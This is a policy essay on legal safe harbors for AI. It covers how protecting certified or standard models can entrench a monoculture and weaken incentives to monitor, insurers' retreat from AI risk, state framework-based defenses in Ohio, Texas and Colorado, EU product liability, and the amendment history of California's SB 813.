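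The two firms would do best if the first used the algorithm and the second used its recruiters. The outstanding applicant would then get a job 88% of the time. The second firm has a reason to use its recruiters, because it never hires her when it uses the algorithm. Either the first firm has already hired her or the algorithm ranks her last. But if a safe harbor protected only employers that used the algorithm, the second firm might keep using it for the legal protection. The law would then maintain a monoculture that the firms would otherwise have ended out of self-interest.

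Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote both papers, now thinks with Hedden that such arguments have some force but do not show that monoculture is bad in general. Both accept that several algorithms together can hold more information than one of similar quality, and that a single algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates, so employers learn less about unfamiliar ones. But someone could combine the separate algorithms into one "ensemble" that performed at least as well as they did. It is unclear whether this is practical, because rival developers would have to let someone combine their products, and a safe harbor that favored one existing model would give them no reason to.

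*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much monoculture could reduce overall welfare in one kind of hiring market, and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The paper leaves open what happens in other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

### The case for a common system

The best argument for a common system is that it may fail less often. If the 100 firms in the earlier example shared a system with a 1% yearly chance of failure instead of 2%, their average loss would fall from $20 million to $10 million. That could be worth a 1% chance of losing $1 billion if the firms and their customers could survive the year in which the system failed.

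A developer with many customers can also spread the cost of testing among them, and one repair can fix a fault for everyone, as with the mortgage software. CrowdStrike added the missing safety check within a week of the outage, though customers on some versions had to wait until August. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that leading products can raise security across the economy, and that having more suppliers could make failures more frequent and more serious.

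A shared model may also make discrimination easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if all employers use one algorithm, anyone who studies hiring results can trace them directly to its rankings. With many algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which employer hires first.

But these advantages depend on someone doing the testing. CrowdStrike had plenty of customers to pay for it, and its tests still missed that the software supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected. The company's shares lost a quarter of their value after the failure. Investors could still punish a company this way under a safe harbor, but they would have less to fear from a failure if customers and victims could not sue.

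Firms can keep a common system and still limit the damage from a bad update. Suppose the developer sends each update to five of the 100 firms and waits a day before sending it to the others. If a bad update causes the failure and the damage appears right away, the loss is $50 million instead of $1 billion. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them, but companies that get the files later wait longer for protection against new attacks.

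Staged release works well for crashes, which everyone notices. It would help less with a credit model that began to reject good borrowers, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The first five lenders might notice nothing wrong for months, and by then all 100 would have the update. To detect this kind of fault, some lenders would have to keep using a different model, or approve a few applicants whom the model rejects and see how many repay.

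### Why insurers fear shared failures

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. An insurer with $70 million that covered the 100 firms with separate systems could pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If the firms shared one system, the insurer would need $1 billion, although the average claims would be the same. An insurer with less than that would look healthy in 98 years out of 100 but could not pay every claim in the other two.

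*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the risk of one failure affecting many organizations at once limits the insurance available for AI. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, has said that insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few general-purpose models for hiring, lending, medicine and legal research, so an insurer with customers in many industries may still face many losses from a single fault.

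The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers surprisingly little. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. That might have made it the largest single loss in cyber insurance history, but it was far below the extreme cases insurers plan for. Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) and did not expect the loss to be material for most insurers. Nearly a year later, people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

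One reason is that the affected companies bore most of the cost themselves. Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, because many policies had low limits and high deductibles. Insurers could fare just as well in a similar AI failure if their policies excluded most of the losses.

### What insurers now exclude

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. A standard exclusion for generative AI has been available for general liability policies since January. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its coverage just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

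These approvals don't show how many companies have lost coverage. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so, and most existing policies still seem to cover AI because they don't mention it. CSIS also reproduces a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes coverage look worse than it is, since the table would still show 98 exclusions if exactly one type of policy fully covered each risk. A few of the risks aren't covered by any of the eight types, which is more worrying.

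Shared failure is only one of the insurers' reasons. They also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully its staff check the results, and they have little idea what a typical claim will cost. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statements with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Some insurers sell coverage for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of coverage per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. But an AI policy from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that use outside services such as ChatGPT. Companies that share a model with thousands of others may therefore have the hardest time insuring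 it.

Organizations that use the system may also be unable to recover much from its developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers use similar terms. A company that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of it could recover at most $60,000, unless an exception applies, such as the developer's promise to cover copyright claims. These contracts already protect developers from claims by their customers. A safe harbor might also stop injured third parties from suing, which the contracts do not do.

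### Insurance without liability

Insurers could help limit concentration. A hospital choosing a model has little reason to care how many other hospitals use it, but an insurer that covers 100 hospitals does. The insurer could charge more to cover hospitals that use a model most of its customers already use, or refuse to cover any more of them. Parametrix similarly advises insurers to spread their risk across industries and service providers.

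A safe harbor could remove that incentive. The legal researchers Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about frontier AI, that liability insurance depends on liability. A company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it. Requiring the company to buy insurance would not help, because the premium would no longer reflect the risk to other people.

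Suppose an insurer expects one hospital's use of a sepsis model to produce $100,000 a year in malpractice claims. It expects $300,000 from a second hospital, which ignores the model's known faults. The insurer would charge the second hospital more and might demand changes before renewing the policy. If a safe harbor blocked all these claims, the insurer would expect to pay nothing for either hospital. It would have no reason to distinguish between them, or to find out how many of its other customers used the same model.

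Weil and Arnold's argument is deductive, and the record of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers would use their influence well. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked customers shallow questions and did not consistently enforce their requirements. If AI insurers behave the same way, a safe harbor would remove less useful oversight than Weil and Arnold fear.

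The argument also applies only to harm for which a victim could otherwise sue. Most of the estimated CrowdStrike losses were the affected companies' own, such as the revenue an airline lost from canceled flights. Under a safe harbor, insurers would still have a reason to watch for shared failures of that kind. They would lose interest in failures that mainly hurt outsiders, such as when a credit model wrongly rejects the same borrowers everywhere but costs each lender little profit.

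Limiting liability would probably make AI insurance cheaper and easier to get. A supporter of safe harbors could argue that insurers are withdrawing from AI because they fear lawsuits, and would return if liability were limited. But if a safe harbor blocked claims after a shared model failed, the victims would bear a loss that insurers with far more money had considered too large to cover.

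## Laws that protect those who follow a risk management standard

A legislature can offer legal protection without steering everyone to the same model. Ohio and Texas have laws that protect organizations partly for following a recognized risk management method, whichever products they use, and Colorado passed a similar law that never took effect. European law gives a narrower benefit to developers whose AI systems meet official standards. These laws may concentrate the market less than protecting certified models would, but a deployer could still keep some of the protection without checking its model's results.

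### Ohio's defense for data breaches

When hackers steal personal data, the people affected may sue the company that held it. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defense against such suits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the frameworks that count, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and one from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Hospitals and other companies covered by certain federal laws can follow the security rules in those laws instead.

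The defense defeats tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security led to the breach. It doesn't apply to claims that the company broke a contract or a statute, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*.

To qualify for the defense, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security program. If the program says that staff will review login records every week, but they stop after a month and hackers then break in, the company should lose the defense. The Ohio State Bar Association agrees that having a program on file isn't enough, but notes that the law doesn't explain how a company can prove that its security measures were sufficient.

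The program only has to conform "reasonably" to the framework, and its scale depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a dentist's office doesn't have to pay for the security a bank needs. This flexibility also makes the protection less predictable. Hunton Andrews Kurth notes that many of the frameworks describe requirements in general terms and tend to have no formal certification process. Whether a company conformed will generally be a question of fact, according to KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, so a company may have to go through much of a lawsuit before it learns whether it is protected.

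There is little evidence of how the defense works in court. The legal database Counsel Stack links the law's *Safe harbor requirements* to two decisions from 2025. In one, a federal court in Ohio let a negligence claim proceed against the benefits company CBIZ, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). In the other, *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), a state court dismissed a suit over a breach at the lottery. Neither result shows whether the defense works. A company often can't use an affirmative defense to end a case at the start, because it usually needs evidence to prove one. Courts also dismiss data-breach suits for many other reasons.

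There is also no good evidence that the law has reduced breaches. Other laws require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. Supporters expected the embarrassment and cost to improve security, but *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. A legal defense might work better than forced disclosure, but this result is a reason not to assume that an incentive changed what companies did just because it seems sensible.

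Other states have adopted versions of Ohio's law that differ in how much they protect companies and what they require. Connecticut's law only prevents courts from awarding punitive damages (Gavejian and Lazzarotti, 2021). Utah's is looser than Ohio's, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, because a company need only "reasonably" comply with its program and may design that program itself instead of using a recognized framework. By October 2025, six states had such laws (Risk & Insurance, *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection*, 2025). Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security called the approach "a promising model" in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick?*, though the center has an interest in laws that reward companies for using its framework.

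### Texas: protection for discovering a violation

Texas applied a similar idea to AI in a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans a short list of mostly deliberate acts, such as developing or deploying an AI system with intent to encourage suicide or discriminate illegally. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

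The law protects both developers and deployers that discover their own violations. They can do so through feedback from someone else, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. (The profile applies NIST's general AI framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.)

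*Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, treats compliance with a framework as a separate defense. The statute's wording favors a narrower reading, in which the framework only supports the internal review. Under the firm's reading, a company could escape penalties by following NIST's profile even if it never found the violation.

The law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, without requiring anything in return. That presumption may not matter much, because most of the bans concern intentional acts. These protections apply only in the attorney general's suits for penalties and court orders, so a person injured by a careless deployer can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

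### Colorado's framework defense and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required much more. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that met the law's specific duties got a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care.

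A company that violated the law could use an affirmative defense if it met two conditions. It had to discover and correct the violation through feedback it had encouraged, testing or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework.

NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Following either does not establish that a particular model is accurate or fair.

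The discovery condition gave deployers a reason to look for problems. Fixing a discriminatory model helped a company earn protection in Colorado, whereas a lender that fixed one might have lost HUD's industry-standard defense. Both Colorado protections applied only when the attorney general sued, so they would not have stopped a rejected applicant from suing under other laws.

The 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower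 Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry opposition, the lawsuit and complaints that the duties were too burdensome. Companies apparently did not think the protections were worth the work required to qualify for them.

The replacement drops both protections, along with the duty of care and the required risk assessments, as Rice (2026) shows in *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws. Deployers must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for a human review, but only where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and must not simply accept its output. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

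Unlike HUD's 2019 proposal, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* provides that using an automated system is no defense to a discrimination claim. Complying with the new law is no defense either. If someone wins a discrimination suit under state law, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and they generally can't use a contract to shift liability for their own conduct. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended.

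Risk management frameworks may still serve as ordinary evidence in Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using them to show reasonable care. Enforcement could start late because, according to LawFuel, a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing either version of the law until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

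### The European presumption and claims for damages

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to meet requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity for systems that meet a harmonized standard, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request and that the EU has officially listed. Regulators must presume that such a system meets whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards had been slow to arrive.

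The presumption makes it easier for a developer to satisfy regulators, but it does not bar a claim for damages, because the court decides a different question. Suppose a sepsis model meets every harmonized standard but misses cases at a hospital whose laboratory returns results slowly, and a patient dies. Regulators would presume that the model met the AI Act's requirements, but the patient's family could still sue the developer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products sold after that date.

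Liability under the directive is strict, so the family would have to prove only that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers safety regulations, so complying with them helps the developer but is not decisive.

Under the directive, breaking safety rules hurts a developer more than following them helps. If a model violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the model was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe. A developer has a defense if a legal requirement caused the defect, but harmonized standards are voluntary, so following one should not normally qualify.

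Most countries' versions may also excuse a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The excuse depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether the developer knew about it, so a developer gains nothing by not looking. The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

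The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or an unfair loan rejection. It applies to developers and others who supply the product, but generally not to a hospital or lender that only uses it. Claims against those deployers depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

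### What happens to a deployer that never checks

| Law | What it protects against | Would a deployer that never checked its results keep the protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Tort claims after a data breach | Not if its own security program required the checks |
| Texas, 2026 | State penalties | Sometimes, if someone else told it about the violation |
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | Suits by the attorney general | Usually not, but some small deployers would have |
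| Colorado, 2027 | Suits over violations it fixes in time | Yes, because the law doesn't require routine checks |
| EU AI Act presumption | Regulators' doubts about the developer's compliance | The presumption doesn't cover the deployer's own duties |

Ohio's law concerns security rather than AI models, so the comparable case is a company that never checked whether its defenses worked. That company should lose protection if it had promised to make those checks. A company that promised very little could argue that a modest program suited its size, though a court might find the program too modest to conform to the framework.

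In Texas, a customer complaint may count as discovering a violation, so a deployer can qualify for the defense without having looked for violations. But the deployer will seldom need it. If a lender never noticed that its model rejected 90% of applicants from one racial group, the lender probably did not intend to discriminate and therefore did not violate the Texas law.

Colorado's 2024 law required deployers to review each high-risk system for discrimination at least once a year. But it excused those with fewer than 50 full-time employees if they met several conditions, such as using the system as the developer intended, not training it on their own data, and giving consumers any impact assessment the developer had supplied. A small lender could therefore have kept the presumption of reasonable care without checking its system's results, and nobody else had to check them.

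The same law also protected the use of particular models. It exempted anyone using a system that a federal agency had approved, or that a company regulated by the Federal Housing Finance Agency had approved or developed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two such companies, so a lender that used their underwriting software would apparently have been exempt. Colorado's process-based law would therefore have given lenders another reason to prefer the software they already had in common.

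As written, the EU's approach does best on this test. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer must monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions and report serious risks, whatever standards the developer has met. De Chiara and colleagues found that users tend to check too little when the developer is liable, and a separate duty to monitor addresses that problem if regulators enforce it.

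### Different models, the same framework

Protecting companies that follow a process standard has a clear advantage over protecting those that use certified or industry-standard models. A lender that finds a better model can switch without losing its protection, and a new developer doesn't have to persuade customers to give up a legal benefit. Supporters can also argue that the standard tells companies what the law expects. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) note that businesses have long struggled with what "reasonable" cybersecurity means.

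Customers would still have some incentive to choose the same products, because AI developers could use a legal defense based on NIST's framework as a selling point, much as CrowdStrike did with bank examiners' standards.

More seriously, companies may produce documents instead of managing risk. In a comment to NTIA, the Cordell Institute, a research center on law and policy, warned against "AI half-measures", meaning procedural requirements that are necessary but don't make anyone truly accountable. If a $50,000 report that prevented no harm earned the same protection as the $300,000 of monitoring in the earlier worked example, the deployer would save $250,000 by buying the report instead.

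NIST's framework calls for monitoring AI systems in use, but it sets no acceptable error rate and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate. A lender could test its model every quarter for problems it was unlikely to have, and file the results. A court could detect this if the law let it examine the quality of the tests, but the more freedom a court has to do so, the less certain the safe harbor becomes. Some uncertainty may be useful, since Kolstad and colleagues showed that companies slightly unsure of the legal standard tend to take extra care.

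Companies with different models can also miss the same faults if they follow the same framework. Suppose 100 lenders each use their own model, and ten of the models wrongly reject people who have changed their names. If each lender designs its own tests and independently has a 50% chance of catching the fault, an average of five faulty models will stay in use, and the chance that all ten will is 1 in 1,024. If all the lenders instead use one framework's list of tests, which has a 50% chance of covering name changes, the average is still five, but the chance that all ten stay in use rises to 50%.

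Even then, a rejected applicant could go to any of the other 90 lenders, so a common framework causes less complete correlated failure than a common model.

Revising the framework can correct an oversight for every company that follows it, if they adopt the revision quickly. Ohio's law lets a company follow the old version for a year after a revision and keep its defense. That may be reasonable for an office network, but an AI model can change several times in a year. The Texas law and Colorado's 2024 law both refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance and allow no such delay. This prevents companies from relying on an outdated version, but it could leave a careful company without protection on the day a new version comes out.

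## California's SB 813: from a shield for certified AI to a system of auditors

Ohio and Texas reward companies for following frameworks that standards bodies publish for everyone. SB 813, a California bill proposed in 2025, would have let private organizations write their own standards and certify AI models against them. Certification would have blocked most lawsuits over injuries the model caused. The bill's author removed that protection before the bill became law in September 2026.

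### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind the bill came largely from people around its sponsor, Fathom. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill.) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written by a Fathom fellow, proposed that the government authorize private bodies to oversee companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Participation would be voluntary. If a private body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from injury and property claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

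If a criminal used a certified model to break into a company's bank account, Ball's proposal would still let the company sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer wouldn't have this protection if an honest customer's model emptied the account by mistake.

A shield for misuse would leave many victims without compensation, because criminals are hard to find and often can't pay. Developers can also do a lot to prevent misuse. Ball's own list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and Ball argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for them. If developers weren't liable, the certifier would have to make sure they did this work.

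Ball prefers private certifiers because a central government regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Several certifiers could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government could see which approach worked. Different tests would also make it less likely that every certified model had the same undetected fault.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already argued for "regulatory markets", partly in work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Companies can choose their regulator but are required to have one, so the government doesn't have to offer them legal protection to join. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it needs a reward like this to attract companies.

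### The March 2025 bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On March 26 its author, Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The new text required California's attorney general to designate one or more certifiers, which it called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing AI models and checking that their developers took heightened care before and after release. The plan had to address cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, manipulative persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape the developer's control. It also had to specify how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. The attorney general would judge the plan's rigor, the staff's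 qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but couldn't change the plan.

A designation lasted three years. The attorney general could revoke it if the certifier's plan was materially misleading, if the certifier systematically ignored the plan or lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The certifier had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements.

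A defendant sued for personal injury or property damage could have raised the affirmative defense that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defense covered recklessness, unlike the RISE Act's shield for developers. The defense did not cover harms such as discrimination in lending.

Tying the defense to the date of the injury meant that a developer couldn't earn a certificate once and stay protected forever, because the defense wouldn't cover injuries that occurred after the certifier withdrew the certificate. But a model's victims depended on how quickly the certifier acted. A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that a developer would remain protected while the certifier was still withdrawing the certificate.

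The bill went well beyond Ball's proposal. It covered every kind of AI, while Ball had left out self-driving cars and robots because he thought existing law suited them reasonably well. It also protected against claims over a model's own errors, not just customers' misuse.

### A reason not to look

The California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the shield in detail in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on April 29. The committee concluded that the defense would protect even a negligent developer, deployer or end user, because it depended only on whether the model was certified.

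It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its fleet of self-driving vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family couldn't hold either the company or the developer liable. The certifier might lose its designation, but that would not compensate the family.

The family could try to argue that running vehicles with known faults was intentional misconduct. But the committee called intent an extremely high bar, and the company presumably didn't mean to kill anyone. The exception still made it risky to know about a fault, and the committee argued that deployers would have an incentive not to examine a certified model, so that nobody could later show they had caused the harm intentionally.

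An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. A fleet company thinks there is a 20% chance that its certified software has a serious fault, which would cause $5 million of injuries this year. An inspection costs $50,000 and would certainly find the fault if it exists. Taking the vehicles off the road to fix it would cost another $2 million.

If the company is liable for faults it fails to find and fix, it inspects. Skipping the inspection costs it $1 million on average (20% of $5 million). Inspecting costs $450,000 on average, because the company pays $50,000 for the inspection and has a 20% chance of paying for the repair.

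Under the March bill, the company owes nothing if it doesn't inspect. If it inspects and finds the fault, it must either pay for the repair or risk a court calling its inaction intentional. A company that takes this risk seriously will pay for the repair, so inspecting still costs it $450,000 on average, and it would skip the inspection even if the inspection itself were free.

Companies have other reasons to inspect their vehicles. A fatal crash would be bad for business, and state regulators could still have stopped the fleet because the bill dealt only with lawsuits. The committee argued deductively and cited no data on how companies respond to this kind of shield. Its argument is strongest for faults that customers and regulators would be slow to notice.

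The committee thought developers would become careless too, because once they had a certificate, they would have little economic reason to look for new risks beyond the certifier's minimum requirements. It wrote that SB 813 would set a ceiling for safety, whereas SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, would have set a floor.

That criticism is a little unfair to the bill. Certifiers were supposed to demand more than ordinary care, keep checking models after release, and require developers to disclose the risks they detected. A developer that ignored a new danger could lose its certificate. But the certifiers' plans did not have to cover deployers. The fleet company would have received the same protection as the developer without promising the certifier anything or having to report the faults it saw.

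### Certifiers competing for clients

The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients could lower their standards in a "race to the bottom". The worst penalty a certifier faced was losing its designation, and it was unclear whether the attorney general could monitor certifiers closely. A certifier also had to audit its own independence, including its board and funding, and report the results.

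Rating agencies paid by bond issuers had the same problem. The shield would have made it worse, since even a distrusted certifier's certificate would have blocked lawsuits. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the threat of revocation after a significant harm would have given certifiers a reason to be strict. But some harms would take years to appear, while a strict certifier could lose a client immediately.

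At first there might have been too little competition for such a race. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, probably had the expertise to qualify. The committee described Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". The coalition of consumer and children's groups wondered whether anyone else could qualify. Fathom stood to gain from a law that made certificates valuable, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

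With only one or two certifiers, developers couldn't shop around much, but revoking a certifier's designation would be harder. If one organization had certified most of the AI models that hospitals and transport companies used, revoking its designation could expose thousands of deployers to liability on the same day. The bill didn't make clear whether existing certificates would survive a revocation. An attorney general who feared the disruption might leave a bad certifier in place, and a certifier that expected this would have less reason to fear revocation.

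### The arguments over the shield

Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that independent experts could devise strong safety standards while remaining accountable to the government. The bill's findings predicted that less risk of litigation would encourage investment, and that compliance would become a "strong market advantage". Supporters expected this advantage to lead developers to compete on safety.

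The advantage can improve safety only if certificates identify the safer models. The March bill would also have let deployers of certified models avoid liability, so customers would have had a reason to prefer those models even if the certificates were a poor guide to safety. Large developers could have afforded certification more easily than small ones, and the legal benefit would have widened their lead.

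The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that the shield was unnecessary. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A company could use its compliance with a certifier's standards to show that it had taken reasonable care if those standards were good, but injured people should still be able to win if they were poor. These lawyers earn money from lawsuits, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives. The best counterargument is that juries make mistakes, so a careful developer can't be sure that evidence of compliance will protect it.

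The shield won little support from the technology industry either. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill. The only supporters on the committee's list were Fathom and 21 individuals. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective criteria, and both groups objected to excluding industry from the certifiers. TechNet wanted California to use established international standards bodies instead. Some of their members might have valued the protection, but the groups evidently didn't think it was worth accepting the rest of the bill.

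The committee also suggested that a certificate might attract developers even without immunity, because customers and government purchasing officers would trust it. That would fit De Chiara and colleagues' finding that developers invest properly in reliability when buyers can see it.

### From immunity to a weak presumption

McNerney agreed to amend the bill in response to the committee's concerns, and the committee approved it 10 to 0. The May 1 version replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. It also removed the protection for deployers and end users, and required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans.

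The presumption was much weaker than the one in ALEC's model bill, which requires a victim to show that the regulations were wholly inadequate. Under SB 813, a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Someone suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed few results. It also concerned only reasonable care, which isn't at issue in a strict liability claim. The March defense would have applied to both negligence and strict liability claims.

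Leaving deployers out also changed the market incentive. A fleet company no longer gained legal protection by choosing a certified model, and it might even have preferred an uncertified one, because a developer without the presumption would be easier to hold responsible for part of the damages.

Another amendment specified that certifiers would certify particular models and applications, not companies, which the March text had left ambiguous. Ball preferred the opposite approach, regulating frontier companies, because they adjust their models almost every week. Certifying a company gives little information about any one model, but a model's certificate soon goes out of date unless it covers later versions, as with medical devices.

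On May 23, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, kept the bill from a vote of the full Senate. The committee's staff had warned of potentially significant costs for the attorney general and the courts. They thought the presumption might encourage additional lawsuits and make cases more complex, whereas the bill's supporters had hoped to reduce litigation.

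### How the shield disappeared

On January 5, 2026, McNerney amended the bill again and deleted the presumption. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations, and their plans had to cover deployers as well as developers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of this version, records TechNet's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 that month.

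The 2026 analyses by the Senate Rules Committee and an Assembly committee don't explain why the presumption was removed. The Judiciary Committee's criticism clearly led to the earlier change from immunity to a presumption, and may have contributed to the removal. Other possible reasons are court costs and opposition from consumer groups, since the coalition had urged McNerney to remove the shield altogether. The Consumer Attorneys and the coalition were still on the Senate's list of opponents in late January, but not on the Assembly committee's list in July.

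The bill changed several more times. A June version required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for advanced safety. Assembly staff estimated that this would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A late August version removed the commission and gave its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

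Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An earlier version of AB 1405 also included a way to report misconduct by auditors.

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, although StateScoop refers to California's new audit requirements. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An Illinois law signed in July, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits.

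Anthropic supported the final version of SB 813, arguing in a letter to legislators that independent evaluators should "check the homework" of AI developers. This suggests that at least one leading developer will support outside evaluation without a legal shield, although endorsing a voluntary law is easier than submitting to a demanding audit.

### What remains of the effect on liability

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still contains one sentence about injury suits. If someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes the amendments that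 added this sentence.

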